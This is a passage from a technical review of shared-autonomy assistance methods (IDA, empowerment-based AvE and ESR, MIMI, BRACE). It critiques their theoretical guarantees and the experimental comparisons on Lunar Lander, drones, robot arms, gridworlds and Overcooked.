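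The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the standard copilot. McMahan and colleagues used a noise setting of 0.2, which they describe as the best in the earlier diffusion study, but that study, by Yoneda and colleagues, used 0.2 for pushing blocks and 0.4 for the lander. A different setting might have reduced the gap, although more noise would also have removed more of the player's intention.

### A guarantee with a large gap in the middle

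McMahan and colleagues also prove that IDA does not make a near-optimal pilot worse, and that with a very poor pilot it does at least as well as the copilot. They conclude that IDA does not degrade human performance, but the proof gives a much weaker guarantee for pilots in between, who include most people.

Their general result says that the total reward with IDA is at least the pilot's own total minus a shortfall of

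β × R × (g / (1 − g))² × D

Here β measures how often the copilot intervenes, R is the range of the reward in a single step, g is the discount factor, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's behaviour differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the common choice of g = 0.99, the squared term is 9,801. Even if β is 1% and D is 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 98 times R. It is therefore of little use in this case, because the difference between any two pilots can't exceed 100 times R anyway.

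The gap exists because the rule scores each command by what an expert would achieve afterward, but the person gives the next command. A fast approach may be best for an expert who can brake at the last moment and disastrous for a beginner. The case for IDA with ordinary players therefore depends on the experiment, which is quite strong, rather than on the theorem.

McMahan and colleagues write that Du and colleagues' method typically performs worse than methods that infer the person's goal, because the assistant does not directly help the person reach a goal. They did not test an empowerment copilot, and they overlook the lander copilot's landing reward.

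### Why the landing rates can't be ranked

It is tempting to put 33% beside 90% and 91.7% and conclude that empowerment lost. The studies share a name for the game but little else:

| Study | Commands | What the copilot learned from | Game | Alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy, Dragan and Levine | Six fixed | Reward including landing, then each player's games | 20 seconds, tougher legs | Chart only | 30–80% |
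| Du and colleagues | Six fixed | Reward including landing, empowerment bonus, 500 games with a slow simulated pilot | 20 seconds | Not tested | 33% |
| Schaff and Walter | Continuous | Reward without landing, 100 million steps with imitations of novices | 1,000 steps | Chart only | 90% |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Continuous | 10 million expert steps | 1,000 steps, pad anywhere | 1.76% | 32.35% |
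| McMahan and colleagues | Continuous | 10 million expert steps, plus the expert's estimates of future reward | 30 seconds, nine sites | 14.0% | 91.7% |

Schaff and Walter read the 30% to 80% range in the first row off a chart. They warn against comparing it strictly with their own 90%, because the 2018 players had fixed commands and a lander whose legs could survive a harder impact. Some impacts that counted as landings in 2018 would therefore have been crashes in Schaff and Walter's version.

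The type of command probably matters a lot. A copilot with six fixed commands can hold a steady descent only by switching the main engine on and off, while one with continuous controls can choose the exact thrust it needs.

Results depend heavily on the conditions even without a copilot. Unaided players landed 1.76% of the time in one study with continuous controls and 14% in another. The difference could come from the time limit, the landing sites, the controller, the players or the amount of practice. Yoneda and colleagues' players had ten practice games with each copilot and ten test games, while McMahan and colleagues' players had 90 games in each condition.

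The diffusion copilot's landing rate was 32% in the 2023 study and 68% in the 2024 study, where a nearly identical version served as the baseline. If a change of laboratory can double the landing rate of one design, the difference between 33% and 91.7% is weak evidence about the designs.

Comparisons within a study are safer. The empowerment bonus added 16 points to one copilot, and selective intervention added 23.5 points to another, but these gains can't be ranked either, because a weak copilot has more room for improvement and different errors to correct. The missing experiment would have one group of players use the same controls to fly alone, with an empowerment copilot, with a minimal-correction copilot and with IDA. A fair comparison would give the copilots equal training time and report which of them had access to an expert. An expert that already solves the game is a large advantage,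 and a designer who has one may not need a general measure like empowerment.

### A drone and a robot arm

Reddy, Dragan and Levine also tested their copilot on a real four-rotor drone. Four people had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. Unlike in the game, the copilot knew where the pad was, but it did not know which object the person wanted to film.

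The four people flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot. They rarely reached the pad alone but reached it consistently with the copilot, which led to significantly more successes and significantly fewer crashes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine still call the evidence "mainly anecdotal" because the sample was small.

Some of the improvement must have come from the copilot's better information, because a motion-capture system gave it the exact position of the drone and the pad, whereas the person could look only through the drone's camera. The copilot also never overrode anyone, and flew the drone only when the person pressed no key. People typically turned the camera toward the object and then let the copilot do the rest. The trial supports this kind of handover but gives no evidence about how people react when a real machine changes their commands.

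Yoneda and colleagues did test continuous changes on a real machine, a UR5 robot arm. Fourteen people watched the arm on video and used two joysticks to place a disk on one of two posts. They made five attempts alone and five with the diffusion copilot. With the copilot, the success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the average time per attempt fell by 31%. The drop in time is more informative because people rarely failed even without help. With only two posts, the task also provides little evidence about situations in which the goal is hard to guess.

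None of these physical tests included an empowerment bonus, but they suggest what could go wrong with one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine pretrained the drone's copilot in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point, with no wind and no errors in its sensors or movements. This was good enough for navigating to a pad. A variance proxy calculated in such a simulation would satisfy the assumption that random disturbances are equal everywhere, because the simulation has none. But the copilot could not learn there that a person loses control near an air vent or in the turbulence close to a wall.

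Schaff and Walter tested their copilot on a simulated drone, with small random pushes to imitate wind, and the results were weaker than on the lander. Of 16 players, 11 crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot was commonly seen stabilizing the drone by overriding players' commands, which caused more attempts to run out of time. Excessive stabilization was therefore a problem for copilots with and without the empowerment bonus, so empowerment alone is not to blame.

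### Goal inference in 2026

The copilots above mostly avoid estimating the person's goal explicitly. Two papers from 2026 return to goal inference and address objections that Du and colleagues raised against it.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called BRACE, which assigns a probability to every candidate goal. A network uses all of these probabilities to set how much of the command comes from the person and how much from an expert program. The goal estimator and the network train together, so the estimates improve in ways that make the assistance more useful. The system helps less while the goal is uncertain and more near obstacles. On average, the expert's share of the command began at 28% and rose to 74% as the goal became clear.

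Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor around obstacles to a target. The same people also worked alone, with Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method and with IDA:

| Assistance | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The lander studies lack this kind of side-by-side comparison, although this one did not include an empowerment copilot. It favours goal inference because the candidate goals were the targets on the screen, and the list always included the right one. Du and colleagues' gridworld assistant also did best when it had a short, correct list. The results do not show how well BRACE would help a person who wanted to stop somewhere other than one of those targets.

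The ranking of the older methods also changed with the task. When a simulated robot arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method and 68% for IDA. IDA's rule may suit this task poorly because it doesn't correct a movement toward the wrong bin if that movement would be good for someone who wanted that bin.

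*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the missing goal with a robot-arm assistant that has no fixed list of goals. Instead, a language model proposes likely next goals based on a description of the scene and of what the person has already done. If the person has just opened the oven, for example, it may propose "put food in the oven". The assistant then infers the most likely goal from the person's joystick movements and combines its own movements with the person's to help reach it.

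If the movements match none of the proposed goals, the assistant returns full control to the person. The goal-inference baseline in the gridworld seems to have lacked this safeguard.

In a study with 12 people doing various tabletop tasks, Fu and colleagues found that their method reduced the time people spent steering the arm and improved satisfaction compared with other shared-control methods. People still had to correct fine errors in the movements it generated.

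Fu and colleagues' approach weakens one of the original arguments for empowerment. In 2020, an assistant in an unfamiliar kitchen had no practical way to list what a person might want to do there, so empowerment had the advantage of not needing a list. A language model can now produce a reasonable list from a description of the room. Empowerment keeps its advantage where the goals are hard to put into words or the assistant has to react within a fraction of a second, as it does on the lander. Fu and colleagues' language model updates its list more slowly than the arm's controller runs, which is acceptable for clearing a table but would be poorly suited to landing a spacecraft.

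## Measuring a user's influence from recorded play

Du and colleagues' bonus measures how widely random thruster commands can scatter the craft, so it cannot measure whether the copilot obeys the pilot. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) proposed a score based on the commands people actually give and what the machine does next. It requires only a recording of someone using the machine, with no simulator, list of goals or landing reward. They call their method the mutual-information-maximizing interface, or MIMI.

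An interface here is any program that turns a person's command into an action, such as a copilot or the software that turns mouse movements into cursor movements. MIMI is meant for cases where nobody knows beforehand what a person's signals should do, such as controlling a prosthetic arm with electrical signals from the muscles.

### The scrambled keyboard

Reddy and colleagues begin with an objection to empowerment. Shuffling the keys of a normal keyboard makes it much harder to use, but the typist's control over the text is unchanged because each key still types exactly one character. An assistant that maximizes only empowerment therefore has no reason to prefer the normal layout, or to avoid swapping the lander's left and right keys.

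To capture ease of use, Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive. Someone using a confusing interface may press keys at random under time pressure, or try one after another to see what they do. Their score therefore adds a measure of consistency to a measure of influence:

I(state; command) + I(command; next state | state) = I(command; state transition)

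I(state; command) measures how much knowing the state helps an observer predict the user's command. It equals H(command) − H(command | state), where H is uncertainty in bits. The H(command) term is needed because a frustrated person who always presses the same key is also perfectly predictable. Their commands don't vary, so H(command) is zero and this part of the score is too.

The term I(command; next state | state) rewards influence. It equals H(command | state) − H(command | state, next state), which is how much information the machine's next state gives about the command beyond what the current state gives. The term is zero if a copilot ignores the keyboard.

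Adding the two parts cancels H(command | state) and leaves H(command) − H(command | state, next state). This is the mutual information between the command and the transition from one state to the next. The score measures how much someone could learn about the commands by watching only the machine.

The cancellation has an awkward consequence, which follows from the formula and is not one of Reddy and colleagues' findings. Suppose a typist is copying a text in an alphabet of four equally common letters, and the text so far always determines the next letter:

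| Keyboard and typist | Predictability (bits) | Influence (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal layout, every key press correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scrambled layout, random key presses | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Any layout, always the same key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The skilled typist scores zero for influence because their next key press can already be predicted from the text, so seeing the next letter adds no information. The confused typist's key presses are unpredictable, but each can be identified from the letter that appears on the screen. The totals are equal, so the exact score is no higher for the normal keyboard, even in the example that motivated it. In English, it would be slightly higher for the scrambled keyboard, because random presses of 26 keys carry 4.7 bits each, while the letters of ordinary text carry about 4.2 bits each if only their frequencies are considered.

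Consistency does raise the total when the machine's response reveals the command less reliably. If half of all key presses produce a random letter, the confused typist's total falls to 0.45 bits. The skilled typist's total stays at 2 bits, because the text reveals the intended key even when the wrong letter appears. The score can therefore favour intuitive interfaces, but only where something such as random disturbances or a copilot that overrides commands obscures the link between the command and the result.

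Reddy and colleagues estimate the score from recordings. They train a small neural network to distinguish real combinations of command, state and next state from fake ones, in which the command comes from elsewhere in the recording. The better the network does on data it has not trained on, the higher the score. To avoid keeping the user waiting, they stop after 1,000 training steps, before the network has learned all it could. The result is therefore a poor estimate of the score in bits, but it may still rank interfaces correctly, which is all the method requires.

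### Half a million recorded steps

Reddy and colleagues first checked whether the score agreed with success in more than 540,000 time steps of data from four earlier projects. The data covered five tasks with 12 participants each. In one, people typed by looking at one of eight buttons while a webcam tracked their eyes. In two others, they used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle. The last two were versions of Lunar Lander played with a keyboard. Every project had compared an ordinary interface with one that learned to assist the user.

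For each person and interface, Reddy and colleagues compared the score with the task reward, such as typing accuracy or points for landing. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the score and the reward rank everything the same way and 0 means no relationship. The score predicted the reward in four of the five tasks.

If the scores and rewards follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that, of two randomly chosen recordings, the one with the higher score would also have the higher reward about 65% of the time. A designer would therefore want more than one recording of each interface before choosing between them. Some of the correlation may also reflect differences between people, since a skilled player might get both a higher score and a higher reward with any interface.

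Averaging over the 12 participants removes much of this problem. In all five tasks, the interface with the higher average score also had the higher average reward. With two interfaces per task, the score and the reward would agree in all five by chance about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the scoring method was fixed in advance, and for one of the lander datasets it was not.

### One step ahead or at the end of the game

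That dataset came from the 2018 trial in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which people played Lunar Lander alone and with a copilot. When Reddy and colleagues first scored it, they found a strong negative correlation between how much influence the players' commands had and how well the players did.

The earlier measurements covered a player's influence only one step ahead. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's effect on where the craft was a moment later. Without a copilot, a player had full control from one step to the next but often lost the craft soon afterward.

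Reddy and colleagues therefore replaced the next state with the state a chosen number of steps later. The correlation was negative for small numbers of steps and positive for large enough ones. For the final analysis they used 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a game, so the score always compared each command with the craft's final state.

A copilot can reduce a player's influence over the craft's next step but increase their influence over where it ends up, as in this invented example. The pad is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the player presses the key for that side. Without a copilot, the craft always moves in the player's direction at the next step, but in 90% of games it eventually tips over and comes down on a random side, so it ends up on the chosen side only 55% of the time. With a copilot, the craft moves in the player's direction at 80% of steps, because the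 copilot sometimes has to level it, but it ends up on the chosen side 90% of the time.

| | Influence one step ahead | Influence on the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| With copilot | 0.28 bits | 0.53 bits |

In the second column, the player has hardly any control without the copilot, but measuring only the first column would make it look as if the copilot had taken away most of the player's control.

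Whether players gained control in the 2020 trial of the empowerment copilot depends on the horizon used to measure their influence. They reported less control over the side thrusters, although most could still steer to the pad. The copilot probably reduced their influence measured one step ahead, but it might well have increased their influence measured at the end of the game.

### Prediction is not always influence

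Over a long horizon, a well-informed copilot can also produce the same score as an obedient one. Suppose the copilot can see the flags and ignores the keyboard. The player still presses left when the pad is on the left, and the craft still lands there. The key predicts the final position perfectly, so the score is 1 bit, even though the key presses had no effect.

The score taken at the end of the game is closer to a measure of whether the craft went where the player was steering than of how much each command contributed. This is because the player's goal determines both the commands and, through the copilot, the result. A single key press among hundreds can rarely move the final position much by itself. It predicts where the craft will land mostly because the player keeps steering toward the same pad.

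This probably did not distort the 2018 data much, because the copilot needed the players' commands to find the pad. If an assistant had other sources of information about the goal, a high score would be much weaker evidence that the person was in charge.

Empowerment does not have this weakness, because its formula uses actions chosen without regard to any goal. If randomly chosen commands predict the result, they must have caused it. A designer could get the same advantage by occasionally replacing a player's command with a random one and measuring the influence of only those random commands. This would make the machine a little harder to fly during the test, and would be unacceptable on a real aircraft near the ground.

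### Choosing the horizon requires knowing something about the goal

The lander result shows that MIMI needs some knowledge of what the user wants, although it is meant to work without any. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The designer has to know whether a command indicates what should happen next, such as which character a typist wants next, or what should have happened by the end, such as where a pilot wants the lander to come down.

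The final state would be the wrong choice for, for example, a drone that inspects roofs and always returns to the same charging pad, because the operator has no influence over where the flight ends. A copilot could skip the roof and fly straight back without lowering this part of its score. A horizon of a few seconds would expose the problem, but only someone who knew that the operator cared about the route would think to use it.

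The right horizon may depend on the assistant as well as on the goal. Reddy and colleagues seem to have kept the one-step horizon for the second lander dataset, where the better interface also had the higher average score. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes the assistant in that study, which estimated how the player believed the craft would respond, inferred from this where they were trying to go next, and acted to get there. An assistant that carries out the intention behind each command can raise a player's influence immediately, whereas the 2018 copilot raised it only over time. The two kinds of assistant are therefore difficult to compare on the same game, because the choice of horizon could determine which one appears to give the player more influence.

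Reddy and colleagues also used knowledge of the task when they reduced the state of the craft to its horizontal position in both lander datasets. This is sensible, since the pad's horizontal position is what changes from game to game, but only someone who knows the game would choose it. The craft's final height would have revealed little about the player's commands, because nearly every game ends at ground level.

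### How far to trust the reversal

Reddy and colleagues openly report that they changed the horizon after seeing that the original one gave the wrong answer. The positive correlation in the 2018 data is therefore not independent evidence that the score works. Anyone who can compare many horizons with the true rewards has a good chance of finding one that works.

The explanation is still believable because the sign changed in an orderly way, from negative at short horizons to positive at long ones, which fits the players' experience of a copilot that ignored commands but prevented crashes. The reversal is good evidence that the horizon matters, but it doesn't show that a designer could have chosen the right one in advance. A designer who relied on the score at the default horizon, without access to the rewards, would have preferred flying alone to a copilot that helped all 12 players land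 more often.

Reddy and colleagues also used the final state for the robot arm's bottle task, based on what they had learned from the lander. A more convincing test would fix the horizon for a new task before anyone looked at the rewards. Readers can also further check the existing data, which the code page, *MIMI* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022), provides along with notebooks that reproduce the paper's figures.

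### Twelve people with a rotated mouse

Even if a score ranks existing interfaces accurately, a program that maximizes it could design a new interface that scores well but works badly. Reddy and colleagues therefore used MIMI to design an interface while people were operating it.

Twelve people with an average age of 27 used a mouse to drive a cursor from the centre of the screen to a random target. The position of the mouse set the cursor's speed and direction, but the interface rotated the direction by some angle. At 90 degrees, for example, pointing up might send the cursor to the right. The angle was the only thing MIMI could change. It worked as follows:

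1. Choose an angle and let the person make ten attempts with it.
2. Estimate the mutual-information score from those attempts.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the score for every angle, and use it to choose a promising angle to try next.

The first five angles were random. Each person tried at most 30 angles (300 attempts) with MIMI and also made 50 attempts with five random angles for comparison. Reddy and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the two conditions.

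In less than 30 minutes, people using MIMI were reaching the targets much more directly than with the random angles. Their cursors wandered in curves at first but tended to move in straight lines after 150 attempts. The rank correlation between the score and the task reward was 0.87, which corresponds to picking the better of two recordings about 84% of the time. The score probably did better here than in the recorded data because only one thing varied, and it greatly affected the task's difficulty.

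MIMI usually settled on either no rotation or 180 degrees. People found 180 degrees (full inversion) fairly easy to use. One participant said they just did the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. Another found angles close to 0 or 180 degrees easier than those close to 90 or 270.

It is unclear why these angles scored higher. At any fixed angle, the cursor's movement reveals the mouse's position, so the exact score should hardly depend on the angle, just as it was the same for the two keyboards. The estimated scores probably varied with the angle for two reasons. People who struggled with an awkward angle sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where the cursor's movement reveals less about the command. The network also had only ten attempts to learn from and little training, so it would detect a pattern more easily in consistent steering than in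 erratic steering. If the second reason was the main one, the method's success depended on the estimator's limitations, and a better estimator could make the method worse. Reddy and colleagues do not report a version that measured influence alone, which would have shown whether adding predictability helped.

Some of the improvement may also have come from practice. The comparison angles changed at random every ten attempts, so people had to start again each time. As MIMI converged, it proposed similar angles repeatedly, so people had longer to get used to them. A group that made 300 attempts with one fixed, awkward angle would have shown how much people could learn without MIMI's help.

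Participants agreed more strongly that the system improved over time with MIMI than with the random angles (5.83 against 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, p < 0.01). They also rated their feeling of control higher with MIMI (4.92 against 4.08), but this difference was not significant with 12 people.

Ten attempts per angle also favour interfaces people learn quickly. Most people would do badly in their first ten attempts at touch typing, even if it would eventually be faster than using two fingers. Someone who will use a prosthetic arm for years might be better off with an interface that takes a week to learn, but MIMI would probably discard that interface within a few minutes.

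### Why inversion scores so well

Mutual information is as high when one variable is reliably the opposite of another as when the two reliably match. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) uses the measure in the other direction, to choose lights, sounds or vibrations that tell a person something only the machine knows. In one example, a display guides someone to a lost phone. The display scores highest if the person's movements vary overall but are completely predictable once the phone's location is known. It would score just as well if the person always walked directly away from the phone as if they always walked toward it.

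In practice, the person usually corrects for the inversion, as MIMI's participants did with the mouse. A designer could also build people's likely expectations into the program. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) extends LIMIT in this way, because mutual information alone does not account for those expectations. For the mouse, this would favour no rotation over full inversion. But the designer must then know what users find natural, a requirement MIMI was intended to avoid.

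### Landing by hand gestures

The second live test used Lunar Lander with continuous controls and a webcam that tracked the player's hand. The command was the four distances from the tip of the thumb to the other fingertips. The interface computed one weighted sum of these distances for the main engine and another for the side thrusters, and MIMI had to find the eight weights.

Random weights made the game almost unplayable. Some required awkward hand contortions, and others never fired the side thrusters. After 200 games, MIMI had found weights that let the player manoeuvre the craft, usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and curling all the fingers slightly fired the main engine. Touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together.

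No gesture fired the left thruster alone, but the player could still descend without tipping over by alternating between the right thruster and the combination of the left thruster and main engine. The mapping therefore suited the task, though a designer might have rejected it as faulty.

The only player was Siddharth Reddy, the paper's first author, who repeated the training three times. Because he knows how the method works, he may have given it unusually clear and consistent commands, and 200 games also gave him a lot of practice. He did not practise with fixed weights for comparison, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from MIMI. It shows that the method can find a usable mapping when nobody has an obvious one in mind, but not how well it would work for other people.

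### Eight numbers

In both live tests, the interface responded only to the person's command, not to the machine's state. A gesture had the same effect whether the lander was upright or about to tip over, so the interface could not stabilize the craft as the lander copilots do. The mouse and gesture results therefore show that MIMI can learn to translate commands, but the evidence about copilots comes entirely from recordings of assistants trained by other methods.

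Training a copilot to maximize the score would be much harder. The largest interface MIMI learned had only eight adjustable numbers, which Reddy and colleagues call the main limitation of their experiments. Even a very small lander network, with 14 inputs, 64 hidden units and six outputs, has 1,350. MIMI's search method takes ten games to test each set of numbers, so it could not tune 1,350 of them in the time a person is willing to play. Reddy and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning methods that need less data.

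## A learned measure of control in larger gridworlds and a kitchen game

MIMI could adjust only eight numbers while a person played. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and three colleagues trained whole neural networks to increase a similar measure of influence. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), needs no list of goals, no reward for completing the task and no simulator that can return to an earlier state. They compared it with AvE, the 2020 method, in harder versions of the gridworld and in a cooking game, and AvE did badly in nearly all of them.

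### Influence as the person really behaves

Where the original definition of empowerment assumes the best possible choice of actions, Myers and colleagues measure the influence of the actions the person really takes. They define effective empowerment as

E = the expected sum over all steps t of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the current state, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the average number of steps from s_t to s⁺, which is 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps at γ = 0.9. γ also gives later terms in the sum less weight.

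The formula has no "max", and it measures one action at a time instead of a whole sequence. It also uses the assistant's actual behaviour, so an assistant that ignored the person's commands would get no credit even if the machine could respond to them. Myers and colleagues called this quantity "empowerment" in an earlier version of their paper and renamed it "effective empowerment" in a revision.

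An invented example with two doors shows the difference. A person stands in a hallway. Half the time they try to go through door C, and the rest of the time they stay put. They never try door B. Looking one step ahead, the two measures are:

| Open doors | Original empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.58 | 1 |

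Unlike the original measure, the new one gives an assistant with time to open only one door a reason to prefer C. Effective empowerment therefore uses some information about what the person wants, though the assistant never has to identify a specific goal.

Effective empowerment is close to the influence part of MIMI's score and shares the drawback that gave the skilled typist a zero. If the person went through C every time it was open, effective empowerment would be zero in every row. A pilot who flies straight to the pad can therefore score lower than one who hesitates between two pads. The problem is smaller when the person's goals vary and the assistant can't see them, because the person then takes different actions in the same state.

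Reddy and colleagues scored the 2018 lander recordings over 1,000 steps, though they did not train an assistant on that score. Myers and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that MIMI and similar methods measured influence over only one step.

### How the assistant learns the measure

ESR estimates influence by comparing two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. It works like this:

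1. Record the person and the assistant acting together. For each recorded moment, pick a state that occurred some steps later.
2. Train one network to turn the moment, including the person's action, into a list of numbers. Train a second network to do the same without the person's action, and a third to turn the later state into a list of the same length.
3. Measure how well two lists match by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Adjust the networks so that each moment matches the state that really followed it better than states that followed other moments.
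4. Subtract the second network's match from the first network's match. The difference is the assistant's reward.
5. Train the assistant on this reward, record more play and repeat.

With perfect training, a match equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the later state's probability after this moment divided by its probability in general. Suppose a person at a fork goes left or right equally often. Going left leads to the west room 90% of the time, and going right does so 10% of the time. The west room makes up 10% of all later states in the recordings.

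If the person goes left and ends up in the west room, the first match is log2(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. Without the person's action, the chance of ending up in the west room is 50%, so the second match is log2(0.5/0.1), or 2.32 bits. The assistant's reward is the difference, 0.85 bits. If the person goes left but ends up in the east room, the reward is −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the person's action and the room. If blocks close both branches, the action changes nothing, so the two matches are equal and the reward is zero.

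Unlike the variance proxy, this reward does not favour places where chance causes the movement. A gust of wind makes the future harder to predict with or without the person's action, so an assistant earns no extra reward by steering into it.

A single reward is still a noisy estimate, as 0.85 and −2.32 show. Myers and colleagues tried replacing it with an average calculated by assuming that the lists of numbers follow a bell curve, but found that this worked less well.

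### The gridworld with up to ten blocks

Myers and colleagues tested ESR in Du and colleagues' gridworld, where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant moves blocks. They used 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They also tested an assistant that moves blocks at random, which Du and colleagues had not done in their 2020 study.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended with about the same reward, but AvE reached it sooner. In the more crowded grids, ESR earned significantly more reward, while AvE did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and a method that estimates the person's reward function also failed in all but the easiest grid.

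Myers and colleagues show these results as learning curves and give no table of final rewards. The vertical scale reaches about 30 with two blocks but only about 10 with ten blocks, so even the best assistant was much less useful in the most crowded grid. The charts cover roughly 250,000 training steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten, which would take a person making two moves per second about 35 hours and 208 hours. So in practice, a designer would have to train ESR mostly with a simulated person.

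One possible reason AvE did worse than chance is the choice of estimate. Myers and colleagues describe AvE as measuring the variance of random end states, although Du and colleagues got their best gridworld results by counting the end states directly. Variance can favour the wrong layout when blocks break up the grid. If a person is equally likely to finish in any cell of a straight corridor of five cells, the variance of their position is 2. In an open area of three by three cells, it is only 1.33, so an assistant using variance would keep the corridor, even though the open area gives the person nine places to go instead of five.

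Planning is another possible explanation. In a separate test, Myers and colleagues made ESR choose the move with the best immediate score, and it did far worse than the normal version, which also considers later scores. Freeing a person from a crowded corner can take several moves that bring no benefit until the last one. If the AvE baseline looked only at the next move, part of ESR's advantage came from planning further ahead rather than a better measure of control. An assistant that plans only one move ahead may also stop moving once no single move improves its score, whereas a random assistant keeps moving blocks and sometimes opens a path.

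Myers and colleagues don't report which estimate or how much planning their AvE baseline used, so the experiment is good evidence that AvE as they ran it fails in crowded grids, but weaker evidence about why. Running both methods with the same planning, and including AvE with direct counting, would help explain the failure. The inventors of the competing method ran the comparison, though one of them, Anca Dragan, was also an author of the AvE paper.

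### The kitchen game

Overcooked is a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. One cook was a program trained to imitate human play, and the other was the assistant, which could carry ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The networks received the kitchen as an image-like grid. Myers and colleagues describe two layouts, a cramped room and a ring-shaped kitchen, and also report results for a third called "asymmetric advantages". The table gives the average reward:

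| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

AvE matched the random assistant only in the ring. It earned 38% less than the random assistant in the asymmetric kitchen and 93% less in the cramped room. Myers and colleagues write that AvE does no better than the random assistant, which understates how badly it did.

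The random assistant is also the strongest baseline for ESR. In the cramped room, ESR earned 18 times as much as AvE but only 32% more than the random assistant. It earned 40% more than the random assistant in the ring and 21% more in the asymmetric kitchen. These gains are useful, but much smaller than the gain over AvE.

The gain in the cramped room, based on 15 training runs, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two gains are less certain. The ring result comes from five runs, and if the margins in the table are standard errors, the gap between ESR and random movement has a p-value of about 0.03, ignoring any uncertainty in the random result. Myers and colleagues don't give the number of runs for the asymmetric kitchen, but if it was also five, the gap there would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

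The experiment did not include a stationary assistant for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether AvE failed to help in the cramped room or got in the way. Myers and colleagues also don't describe how they calculated AvE's score in the kitchen. If they used the variance proxy, they could have applied it to the cook's position, the contents of the pots or every cell of the image, and a poor choice could account for some of the failure. Still, needing a different choice for every task is a disadvantage, which ESR avoided by working from the whole image.

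In one recorded example from the ring, ESR's assistant waits for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one to the same pot, although another pot is nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant is increasing the effect of the other cook's action. An assistant trained to serve as many dishes as possible might have filled the other pot first. A person may prefer an assistant that follows their lead, but no person took part, and one example isn't enough to tell how often the assistant behaved this way.

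### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove a result that connects effective empowerment with how well the person does, to their knowledge the first formal link of this kind. Under certain assumptions,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. At 0 they choose at random, and the higher it is, the less often they pick a worse action.

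The formula can be rearranged to give a minimum for the person's average reward, (e/β) × √E. If β is 10 and effective empowerment (E) is 4, the minimum is 0.54. An assistant can raise this minimum without raising the reward itself. Suppose one assistant gives the person an effective empowerment of 4 and a reward of 0.9, and another gives them 5 and 0.65. ESR would prefer the second assistant, which has the higher minimum (0.61), but the person would get more reward with the first.

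The theorem depends on four assumptions, and a landing task fits none of them well:

- **The person's goals are spread evenly over all states.** A pilot would be as likely to want to hang upside down in mid-air as to land between the flags. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals would require a correction term.
- **Every state stays reachable.** A crashed lander can't fly again. If a new game counts as a continuation of the old one, the craft can return to the air, but then a crash is merely a restart.
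- **The person's mistakes are random, and costly ones are rarer.** A slow pilot makes mistakes because the right command comes too late, and these can be the most costly of all.
- **The horizon is very long.** With γ at 0.9, as in the gridworld experiments, ESR would look only a fifth of a second ahead on average in a game with 50 steps per second.

The long horizon also causes a problem that Myers and colleagues don't discuss. Because the person's total reward always lies between 0 and 1, each step counts for less as the horizon grows. Suppose a choice between two actions affects only the next ten steps. These steps make up 65% of the total reward when γ is 0.9, but only 1% when γ is 0.999. A person with a β of 10 could pick the better action almost every time at the lower γ, but at most 52.5% of the time at the higher one, because the choice hardly affects their total.

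As the horizon grows, the person's choices become nearly random and each action has less effect on the distant future. Effective empowerment and the guaranteed minimum reward then shrink toward zero. A β of 1,000 would restore sensible choices at γ = 0.999, but the minimum is also divided by β, so an effective empowerment of 4 would guarantee a reward of only 0.005. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect ESR to help a pilot, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

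### Would ESR work on a shared machine?

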